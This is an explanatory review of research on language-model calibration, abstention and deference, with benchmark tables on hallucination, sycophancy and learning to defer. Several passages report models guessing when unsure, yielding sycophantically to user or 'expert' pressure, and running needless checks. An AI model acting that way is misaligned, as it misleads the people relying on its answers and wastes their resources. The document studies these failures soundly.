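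Many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. For example, a model might learn in training that it often gets certain kinds of question wrong, and produce a low probability for them without estimating any variance. A closer test of precision weighting would attach a document to each question, vary the document's reliability, and check whether a single internal estimate of that reliability affected both how much the model relied on the document and how often it abstained.

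### How scoring rewards guessing

The four models' thresholds ranged from 38% for Gemma to 77% for GPT-4o, so training probably has a large influence on when a model abstains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring models teaches them to guess. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A developer who wants a high score would do best to train the model never to abstain.

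*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that one gives very little. It also explains why models can only guess at some facts. Some facts, such as the birthday of a person who is not famous, follow no pattern and may appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the training examples are one-off facts like these, a model whose probabilities match the data should get at least about 20% of such questions wrong.

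The *Nature* paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, this time without multiple-choice options. The table shows the percentage of each kind of response, first with no instructions about scoring and then with an instruction to always give a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
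| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without instructions, o4-mini had the higher accuracy and would rank first on most leaderboards, although it made nearly four times as many mistakes as GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's score with guessing shows that it could answer at least as many questions correctly, but it usually abstained instead of guessing.

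GPT-5-mini's abstentions also lost far fewer right answers than GPT-4o's for each wrong answer they avoided. Compared with always guessing, they removed 559 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and only 58 right ones, so they were worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about a tenth of the credit for a right one. Part of the difference comes from the question format. An unsure model is still often right when it chooses from four options, some of them absurd, and abstaining loses those right answers. Without options, a guess about an obscure fact is nearly always wrong. The multiple-choice experiments therefore probably understate the value of abstaining on open questions.

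### Stating the penalty

The *Nature* paper proposes subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and a right one earns 1, the model should answer when its confidence is above *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

The researchers tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. With a penalty of 1 for mistakes, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the penalty was kept secret and 0.18 when it was announced. The other three models also improved, so all four could adjust to some extent when they were told the penalty. But with announced penalties of 3 and 9, all four averaged less than zero, and each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

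They also tested a simple safeguard that generated two answers to each question and checked whether they were consistent. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score whether or not the researchers announced the penalty. But when they didn't announce a penalty, it lowered plain accuracy in all four models, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. Adding the safeguard would therefore make a company's model more reliable but lower its place in most rankings.

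Announcing the penalty requires no retraining. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar approach that also gives the model written principles about humility. But people rarely say how much a mistake would harm them. Someone who asks about a drug dose is unlikely to add that a wrong answer would be a hundred times worse than no answer, so the model has to estimate this.

Another option is to change what training rewards. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, which trains a model to state a well-calibrated confidence along with its answer. This addresses the weakness that Kumaran found in verbal confidence, though a model would also have to learn to act on the confidence it states.

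### Questions with no answer

Every question in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments had a correct answer. Real questions can rest on a false assumption, lack necessary details or concern something nobody knows. In these cases, the model should abstain however much it knows about the subject.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that included these types. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Additional training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. This is likely because the training mostly uses problems that have answers and rewards the model for finding them, which strengthens the incentive to guess.

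*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't. If so, the fourth premise fails for these models on unsolvable problems, where abstaining is always right. Gemma 4 had almost the opposite problem, because it clearly acted on a signal that was only weakly related to whether it was correct.

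### Current models

These models are all old now, and newer ones do considerably better on at least one test that penalises guessing. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. Scores range from −100 to 100. The best models scored slightly above zero when Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

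Better knowledge accounts for some of this progress, but how often models abstain also affects the ranking. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but came third. Its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and abstained on only about 10%, so when it did not know the answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was no higher than 66%, so it must have answered at most about 12% wrongly and abstained on at least 22%.

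## Whether models defer to others when they should

A model needs to judge only its own answer to abstain well, but to defer well it must also judge someone else's. The fourth premise in the case for precision weighting therefore requires, for deference, that a model use both its confidence in its own answer and an estimate of the adviser's reliability.

### How far advice should move an answer

Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answer to a question with two options, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time chooses the other option. Before the model hears from the adviser, the odds that it is right are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The adviser would disagree with probability 0.2 if the model were right and 0.8 if it were wrong. Under Bayes' theorem, the new odds are 2.33 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.58. The model's confidence in its first answer should therefore fall to about 37%, so it should switch. If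 the adviser had agreed, the odds would have risen by a factor of 4 and the model's confidence to 90%.

An adviser's accuracy acts much like precision in the rule for combining two estimates. With two options, advice that is right half the time multiplies the odds by 1, so it has no effect, and more accurate advice shifts the odds more. An ideal reasoner switches to the adviser's answer when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. This is the same as the deferral threshold when there is no penalty for asking.

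The calculation assumes that the model and the adviser make mistakes independently, so both would be right on 56% of questions like this one. If they share some mistakes, both might be right on 65%. Only the model would then be right on 5% of questions, and only the adviser on 15%. A disagreement should therefore lower the model's confidence further, to 0.25, and agreement should raise it less, to 0.81.

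### Advice for and against

Before the experiments on abstention, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues compared language models with this ideal in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025). They tested Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 questions about city latitudes, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees, and measured its confidence from its corrected output probabilities. A second prompt then described an invented adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with Gemma, disagreed or gave no answer.

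The second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The researchers could record Gemma's confidence in an answer and then hide that answer because a language model has access only to the text in its prompt. Hiding an answer this way is impossible with people, who remember what they said.

With the answer hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average, while supporting advice changed it by 1.095 times. If an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees with a model that is 70% confident, the model's confidence should fall to 61% and it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as far, to 46%, it would switch. GPT-4o had similar ratios, 2.44 and 1.08, while the larger Gemma 3 27B had a wider gap, at 3.40 and 1.26.

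The confidence at which Gemma 3 12B was equally likely to keep its answer or switch shows the size of the problem more clearly.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma treated an adviser who was right 60% of the time roughly as an ideal reasoner would treat one who was right 92% of the time. Its switching point rose with the adviser's accuracy, but it gave all three advisers far too much weight. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss and should have had no influence.

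Shared mistakes might justify part of the imbalance between opposing and supporting advice. The prompt said the adviser had trained on exactly the same dataset, which makes shared mistakes more likely, and the ideal calculation ignored this. But shared mistakes justify a larger response to opposing advice only when the adviser is more accurate than the model. When the adviser is less accurate, they justify a smaller response, so they can't explain why Gemma gave way to an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss.

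Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may make models too deferential. They also point out that simple people-pleasing should make models overweight supporting advice too, which they hardly did.

### The effect of seeing its own answer

Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21. When given opposing advice, it switched answers 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. An ideal reasoner would not become more confident from seeing its answer, because its confidence would already reflect its reasons for choosing that answer. Gemma in effect counted the same evidence twice, as the models in Naphade's experiment seemed to do with paraphrased passages.

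The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. Gemma was also not simply copying the answer it saw. In a task where it had to pick the even number, it changed a wrong answer that the researchers had planted 74.5% of the time, but changed its own visible answer only 8.8% of the time.

These two biases have opposite effects on confidence, so they can cancel out and be missed. When Gemma 3 27B was shown both its own answer and opposing advice, its final confidence was on average within 0.01 of the ideal. When its answer was hidden, its confidence was 0.34 too low. A developer who tested the model only with its answer visible would conclude that it handled criticism almost perfectly, and might be surprised when it gave in too easily after the software trimmed earlier turns, including its answer, from a long conversation. In GPT-4o the biases did not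 cancel out, and its confidence was 0.25 too low even with its answer visible.

### Sycophancy and uncertainty

An ideal reasoner can change its answer when someone disagrees, and does so more readily when it is unsure. When a model drops its answer because a user disagrees, however, researchers usually call it sycophancy. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate sycophancy from this kind of reasonable updating with a method called MUSE.

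They tested seven models on medical, economics and business questions. To measure uncertainty, they sampled each model's answer 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and calculated the entropy of the answers:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of samples that gave each answer. *H* is 0 if every sample is the same and 1 if the samples split evenly between two answers. In the test itself, the model chose from four options, and the researchers then proposed a fifth, which was always wrong, and asked it to keep its answer or switch. The table shows how often the models switched, as an average percentage over the seven.

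| Questions | All | No initial uncertainty (*H* = 0) | Some initial uncertainty (*H* > 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3 | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Medical treatment | 26.6 | 24.5 | 35.1 |
| Economics | 12.6 | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| Business | 19.2 | 16.2 | 29.9 |

Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and switching at higher entropy "uncertainty-driven conformity". The models switched more when they were uncertain, as they should, which supports the fourth premise. Llama 3.3 70B showed the largest difference, switching on 7.0% of the economics questions on which it was certain and 77.2% of those on which it was uncertain. However, its overall switching rate of 9.9% implies that it was uncertain on only about 4% of the economics questions, or roughly 35.

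Guo and colleagues argue that earlier tests overestimated sycophancy by ignoring uncertainty. By their own figures, however, leaving out the uncertain cases lowers the average sycophancy rate by only two or three percentage points, because the models gave the same answer every time on most questions and still sycophantically changed many of those answers.

Some of this switching may not be sycophancy. The fifth option was new, and a model that always picks the same answer out of four may still find a fifth more plausible. Even at zero entropy, models switched more often when the researchers proposed the wrong answer that the model had found most plausible. They also tended to switch more when the prompt attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists, as an ideal reasoner would.

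### Whether identical answers mean certainty

A hundred identical samples don't rule out a small amount of doubt. If a model had a 3% chance of giving a different answer on each sample, it would still produce 100 identical answers about 5% of the time. With a 6% chance, it would produce 50 identical answers about as often.

The more serious difficulty is that a model can repeat a wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong. They called the mistake self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent mistakes than smaller models, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent ones.

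Measuring the spread of a model's answers separated right answers from inconsistent mistakes well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent mistakes, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. This is almost true by definition, since these mistakes have no spread. Zero entropy in MUSE therefore shows only that a model's answer is stable. Some of the switches that Guo and colleagues call pure sycophancy were away from wrong answers, where being more willing to defer would have helped if the advice had been good.

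A second model may help catch self-consistent mistakes, where a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. When Qwen2.5-14B made such a mistake, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on a second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer, and combined it with a detector trained on the first model. This raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent mistakes on trivia questions from 0.85 to 0.93. Deferring can therefore be worthwhile even when a model's answers show no sign of doubt, but the model would need some other reason to defer.

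### Experts, friends and other models

In most conversations nobody states an adviser's accuracy, so a model has to infer it from a description of the adviser. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, general reasoning and ethics. They told the models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. They chose at random whether that answer was right or wrong, so the advice was useless on average, whatever its supposed source.

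The models still followed experts much more. When nine advisers were all wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer this often:

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| General reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Ethics | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Advice from friends influenced the models about as much as advice from language models. The models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong without any advice, so advice did not cause all of their mistakes.

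In a second experiment, one person and one language model disagreed. The models rarely changed their original answer, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question. If the person was a friend, the figure was only 28% to 40%.

For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far wrong advice on the reading questions moved the log-odds. Nine experts moved them by 7.97, nine language models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. If the nine had answered independently, these shifts would be right for experts who are each correct 71% of the time, language models 60% and friends 56%. That ranking is not unreasonable, since the model had no way of knowing that the advice was random, and nine real experts who agree are usually worth listening to. Bajaj and Tiganj show that a label alone can change how much weight advice gets, which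 is a risk because anyone can claim to be an expert. They can't show that the weights are wrong, because a real expert's answers would not be random.

### Treating an opinion as evidence

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's statements with each other, a method that works even when a question has no agreed answer. The model estimates how probable an outcome is, and how probable some piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were not. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability the model should reach after seeing the evidence. For example, estimates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.67.

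The researchers then asked for that last probability in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named person who believed the outcome would occur, and with the user saying "I believe" it would. They counted it as sycophancy if the answer moved further towards the user's view than towards the named person's. Without this comparison, a test would also count the ordinary effect of hearing that somebody holds a view.

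When the models stated a probability directly, the user's opinion had more effect than the named person's in all six models listed. The additional shift in log-odds ranged from 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 52%, to 1.163 for Llama 3.2 1B, enough to raise it to about 76%. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift came from hearing anyone's opinion, since it moved by 0.323 for the named person and another 0.075 for the user.

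The comparison assumes that the user knows no more than a stranger. That is reasonable for a moral judgement about a fictional story, but a patient describing their own symptoms usually does know more, so a model would be right to give the patient's account extra weight.

Atwell and colleagues also found that sycophancy sometimes brought models closer to the Bayesian answer. This occurred when a model had moved too little in response to the evidence and sycophancy happened to push it further in the same direction. If the model had already moved too far, the push increased its error. They then trained Llama 3.2 1B to prefer answers consistent with its own estimates, which reduced the extra shift towards the user from 1.163 to 0.408 with one method and to 0.120 with another. With the second method, however, the named person's opinion came to have a large effect of its own, so the model was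 still easily swayed by opinions in general.

### Relying on an imperfect partner

In all these experiments, a model receives advice and decides whether to take it. In practice, it may also have to choose whether to hand a job to a partner, pay for a check or do the work itself, and each choice affects what it learns about the partner. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios of this kind, each with three decisions in a row. The prompt states every probability and cost, so the researchers could calculate the best action at each point.

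In one scenario, a partner is either good at a type of job, with a 90% chance of success, or weak, with a 30% chance. The probability that the partner is good starts at 70%. The model delegates a small job and the partner succeeds, which raises that probability to 87.5%. A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability, after which good and weak are equally likely. The probability that the partner is good therefore falls to 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50%, or 72.5%, which gives the partner a 73.5% chance of success on the final job. Failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18. A guaranteed backup costs 3.5, so the model should delegate. If the partner had failed the first job, delegating the final one would have an expected cost of 5.88, and the model should use the backup.

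The hierarchical Gaussian filter discounts old evidence in a similar way when it expects change.

The table shows how often each model made the best choice at all three stages. It also shows two kinds of mistake that the researchers examined separately. The first is buying a test of a partner in 32 scenarios where no test was worth the price. The second is failing to accept a small immediate loss in 15 scenarios where accepting it would have revealed something useful about a partner.

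| Model | All three choices best | Needless tests (of 32) | Chose to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

Together, the models bought 108 needless tests, and 61 of these would have been worthless even if free, because no result would have changed the decision. For example, if a partner is worth relying on whenever their chance of success is above 60%, and a failed test would only lower that chance from 90% to 75%, the test is pointless. A model that checks everything is not using its estimate of the partner's reliability to decide when checking is worthwhile, though it may look careful.

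Sonnet's mistakes show that a model can check readily and still miss chances to learn. In seven pairs of similar scenarios, it bought a useful audit every time but never divided the work in a way that would have given it the same kind of information.

Models can also adjust in the right direction after seeing evidence and still choose badly. In one scenario, the best choice was a basic contract after a partner succeeded and a performance contract after a partner failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. Both models were right to become more cautious after a failure, but they were too cautious in both cases.

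### When models receive the correct probabilities

Poor choices like these could come from misjudging the partner's reliability or from misusing an accurate estimate of it. To find out which, Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and told the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, updated after every observation.

This helped surprisingly little. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. Across all seven models, 18 of 396 decisions improved and 10 got worse, counting only valid answers to identical situations. Qwen had the largest apparent gain, from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, mostly because it gave more answers in a valid format.

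Most of the 396 decisions were already right, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also ran each scenario only once, and some answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway. Still, the result counts against the idea that a better precision estimate alone would improve deference. These models had a perfect estimate of reliability and still made mistakes in weighing it against the costs. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score shows that a language model can do this weighing well, at least when all the rules are written out.

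### Learning from an expert's record

Engineers can train a system to decide when to defer, rather than rely on a model to work it out, an approach called learning to defer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave this approach much of its present form. The system has a classifier and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. It trains on past cases that include both the right answer and the expert's answer.

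To train a network to follow the deferral rule case by case, Mozannar and Sontag treat deferring as one more possible answer. The network divides a total of 1 among the ordinary answers and the option to defer, and training minimises

−log(share of the right answer) − *r* log(share of deferring),

where *r* is 1 if the expert was right on that case and 0 if not. The first term rewards the network for the correct answer, and the second rewards it for deferring, but only where the expert succeeded.

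Suppose the three possible answers to a case have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert has a 0.8 chance of being right. The best shares are these four numbers divided by their sum, 1.8, which gives 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06 for the answers and 0.44 for deferring. Deferring has the largest share, so the system defers.

A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag explain why this can do worse when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. Suppose the expert is always right on 60 cases and only guesses on another 40. A classifier trained on all 100 might get 70% of each group right. With the expert handling the 60 and the classifier handling the 40, the pair would get 60 + 28 = 88 right. If the classifier had instead concentrated on the 40 and got 95% of them right, the total would be 98.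 Training both parts together lets the classifier specialise where the expert is weak.

### Experts who change

Most work on learning to defer since then has assumed that an expert's reliability stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. A system that had learned only their average accuracy would defer to them too little early in the morning and too much later on.

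The system adds a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, and feeds it the expert's latest result, so it estimates both which cases suit the expert and how reliable the expert is now. On photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was consistently more accurate than a standard system that ignored time. The experts were simulated, though for the photographs their accuracy was based on records of real annotators.

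The system can observe the expert only on cases it defers, and on all others it relies on the last result it observed. If a tired expert makes a mistake and the system stops deferring, it may not detect that the expert has recovered. An occasional deferral that looks slightly worse than not deferring could therefore be worthwhile for the information it provides. Sonnet and Haiku almost always got this choice wrong in Chu and Huang's scenarios.

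Other recent work considers systems with several experts. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) studies cases where a few experts are the best choice for most inputs. It also describes a two-stage version of learning to defer, which leaves the existing models unchanged and trains only the rule for choosing between them. This suits large language models, which are often available only in finished form. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose both the expert and the information to give that expert, since a specialist may do much better with one more test result.

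### Learning who is better, or weighing what they say

Precision weighting uses reliability to combine two sources, which can give a more precise estimate than either alone, while learning to defer uses it to pick one. When the choice is between two answers, there is nothing to average, so picking the source that is more reliable on that question is as good as combining them.

The larger difference is that a rejector can learn from past results when to defer, so it doesn't need the model to estimate its own uncertainty. In the earlier example, a system was 95% confident on every question, including those that involved a common misconception. A rejector could learn that the helper does better on certain topics and defer on those, even though the model's confidence stayed at 95%.

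To measure a helper's reliability, a model needs a record of the helper's answers to cases whose correct answers are known. A hospital might have such a record for its radiologists. A chatbot has none for a stranger who says its last answer was wrong, so it has to judge the stranger's reliability from the conversation. Gemma deferred to a coin toss when it had to make this kind of judgment.

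## When the estimate of reliability is itself wrong

Gemma deferred too readily because it misjudged its adviser. A model that misjudges its own reliability can make the opposite mistake and fail to defer when it is confident but wrong. The fifth premise in the case for precision weighting is that a model's estimates of reliability remain informative in the cases where it is wrong. If that is false, a model that defers only when its confidence is low will not defer where deferring would help most.

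Even a well-calibrated system will make some confident mistakes. Suppose it has a confidence of 0.6 in its answers to 200 questions and 0.97 in its answers to 800 others. It should get about 80 of the 200 wrong and 24 of the 800. If it defers whenever its confidence is below 0.8, it avoids the 80 mistakes but not the 24, and no threshold could avoid those without deferring on every question. Those 24 mistakes may be tolerable. But if the system were badly calibrated and got 200 of the 800 wrong, it would still answer all 800.

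### Far from the training data

A learned variance describes the errors a network made on its training data. A driver who has learned one precision for clear air and another for fog has not learned one for snow. In Granier and colleagues' network, a snowy day that activated the clear-weather unit would get the clear-weather precision.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that distribution shift can even push confidence towards certainty in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so the score for each class is a straight-line function of the input. Each pattern applies in one region of the input space, and there are finitely many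 regions.

Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards along a straight line. A straight line cannot re-enter one of these regions after leaving it, so it eventually stays in one for good. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical rates, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, and the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

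For example, suppose the scores for two classes at distance *d* are 0.5*d* and 0.3*d* + 1. At a distance of 10 the gap is 1, which gives the leading class a probability of 73%. At 50 the gap is 9 and the probability is 99.99%, although the network has never seen anything like this input. Temperature scaling only moves the problem to larger distances. With the constant of 4.1 that Kumaran and colleagues used for GPT-4o, the probability would be 90% at a distance of 50 and 99.99% at 200. Hein and colleagues point out that an option to reject uncertain inputs would not help either, because the output shows no uncertainty.

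The same geometry affects networks that predict a variance. If a ReLU network outputs the logarithm of a variance, that output also eventually changes at a constant rate. The predicted variance could then grow without limit or shrink towards zero, depending on a slope that was never checked against training examples.

Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be moved outwards forever as the theorem requires, although Hein and colleagues could still construct images that produced high confidence. The theorem also doesn't apply to some designs, such as radial basis function networks. Each unit in these networks responds only to inputs near a stored example, so far from all the examples every class gets about the same probability. For ordinary networks, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them.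 This also reduced confidence on photographs from unrelated datasets.

### Confidence in current language models

The theorem does not directly cover language models, because their inputs come from a fixed vocabulary and their layers usually rescale activity. Their confidence under distribution shift therefore has to be measured. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This would be expected if confidence varied less than difficulty. A model that was always 75% confident would be overconfident by 35 points on a test where it got 40% right, and underconfident by 20 points on a test where it got 95% right. A model that used such confidence to decide when to defer would ask for help too often on easy questions and too rarely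 on hard ones.

Training can improve calibration, but the improvement only partly transfers. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to report better-calibrated confidence on mathematics problems. Calibration also improved on science questions and trivia, but noticeable errors remained. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested Mistral-7B on unfamiliar data and found that the main calibration failure was overconfidence.

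Confidence estimates read from a model's internal activity can also be wrong. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from this activity whether a model could answer a question. The probes worked well on questions like those in their training data, and fairly well on new datasets from the same subject. But they did not transfer consistently between subjects, such as from factual knowledge to mathematics.

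### Why labels do not teach a network what it doesn't know

A network would be safer under distribution shift if it could learn to report its own lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. Some methods try to teach this directly by training the network to output a spread of possible probabilities instead of a single one. The spread should be narrow when epistemic uncertainty is low and wide when it is high. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that the usual way of training these networks does not reward them for reporting epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

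Their simplest example is a coin that has landed heads 6 times in 10 tosses. One network assigns all its probability to a heads rate of 0.6, while another splits it equally between 0.4 and 0.8. If the loss is the squared difference between the heads rate and the outcome, averaged over the network's distribution, the first network has a loss of 0.24 and the second has a loss of 0.28. The extra 0.04 is the variance of the second network's distribution. Any such spread raises the loss, so training rewards complete certainty, whether the data contain 10 tosses or 10,000.

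A common fix adds a penalty for certainty, but the size of the penalty largely determines how much uncertainty the network reports. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured the reported uncertainty on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (complete ignorance). With a very small penalty, the best-scoring belief had an uncertainty of 0 after only 10 tosses. With a large penalty, the uncertainty was still 4.9 after 100,000 tosses. The results were much the same for a heavily biased coin.

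The underlying difficulty is that no label records how unsure the network should have been. A network estimating a coin's bias should be much less certain after three tosses than after a million, but the loss compares its prediction with one toss at a time and ignores how many came before. The theorems show that penalties can be too large or too small to work, but they don't rule out every value in between.

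This result does not rule out learned precision. The methods described earlier can estimate the variance of a network's errors, but they cannot learn from ordinary labels alone how much of that variance comes from ignorance, the part an expert could help with.

### Learning from pairs of answers

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) avoid this limit by collecting two independent answers to each question. They train the network to predict both, giving it the first answer as input when it predicts the second. If the network already assigns the correct probability to each possible answer, the first answer can't improve its prediction of the second. If the prediction does improve, the probabilities it assigned without the first answer were inaccurate.

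Suppose a network gives a 50% chance of heads for every coin in a collection. If all the coins are fair, seeing one toss does not help predict the next. But if half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half land heads 10% of the time, and the network can't tell them apart, seeing one head should raise the predicted chance of another to 82%. Johnson and colleagues calculate the epistemic variance as

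*V* = *p* × (*p*′ − *p*),

where *p* is the probability of an answer and *p*′ is its probability after the network has seen the same answer once. For the fair coins, *V* is 0. For the biased coins, it is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. This is exactly right, because the true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 each lie 0.4 from the prediction, and 0.4² is 0.16.

Johnson and colleagues proved that a network well calibrated on pairs also gives the correct epistemic variance, on average over the cases it can't tell apart. They call this property second-order calibration, which is unrelated to the second-order errors in Granier and colleagues' network. In use, the network doesn't need a real second answer, because its own guess can serve as the first. In small experiments with synthetic text and simulated navigation, the method detected false statements and unsafe actions that had never appeared in training.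 *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the approach to more than two labels per question.

These methods answer the objection that epistemic uncertainty cannot be learned, but they don't establish the fifth premise. Their guarantee holds only for questions like those in the training data, so it can still fail under distribution shift. They also measure how well the network predicts the answers people would give, not whether those answers are true. If the people who supplied the training answers all share a misconception, the network will have low uncertainty about what they would say, and correctly so, even though the answer is false.

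### Estimating the reliability of the estimate

If an estimate of precision can be wrong, a system could also estimate how reliable that estimate is. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, models this with a single multiplier, *τ*, that scales the precision of the prior and of every source. The system is uncertain about *τ* and revises its estimate as evidence arrives.

Because *τ* multiplies every precision, it cancels out of the gain. If *τ* is 0.25 on the driver's clear day, the gain and the estimate are still 0.8 and 24.8 metres, but the variance rises from 0.8 to 3.2. Doubt about overall precision therefore makes the system less certain without changing how it weights its sources. Such doubt could lead a driver who hadn't noticed the fog to ask for help, but not to rely less on eyesight.

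The multiplier also helps when sources conflict. With the basic rule, the driver who expected the van at 20 metres and saw it at 60 still had a variance of 0.8. Suppose the driver's belief about *τ* starts as a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, with a shape of 2 and a mean of 1. After the conflict, Bayes' theorem lowers the mean of *τ* to about 0.015, and the variance calculated from that mean rises to about 52.

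But suppose memory and eyesight both put the van at 20 metres when it is really at 40. Their agreement raises the mean of *τ* to 1.25 and lowers the variance to 0.64, so the driver becomes surer of a wrong answer. Adding a level to estimate the reliability of *τ* would not help, because it would use the same two readings and need its own prior, which could also be wrong. The same is true of every level added after that.

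Bogdan also tested whether more reasoning helps language models recognise questions that have no determinable answer. In Bogdan's model, each further piece of evidence commits the system to a firmer estimate of its own reliability, and Bogdan penalises this commitment. A system that is very unsure of its reliability should therefore stop early. The penalty is debatable, and Bogdan acknowledges that the result would disappear if the system only maximised expected benefit, since learning about its own reliability would then do no harm.

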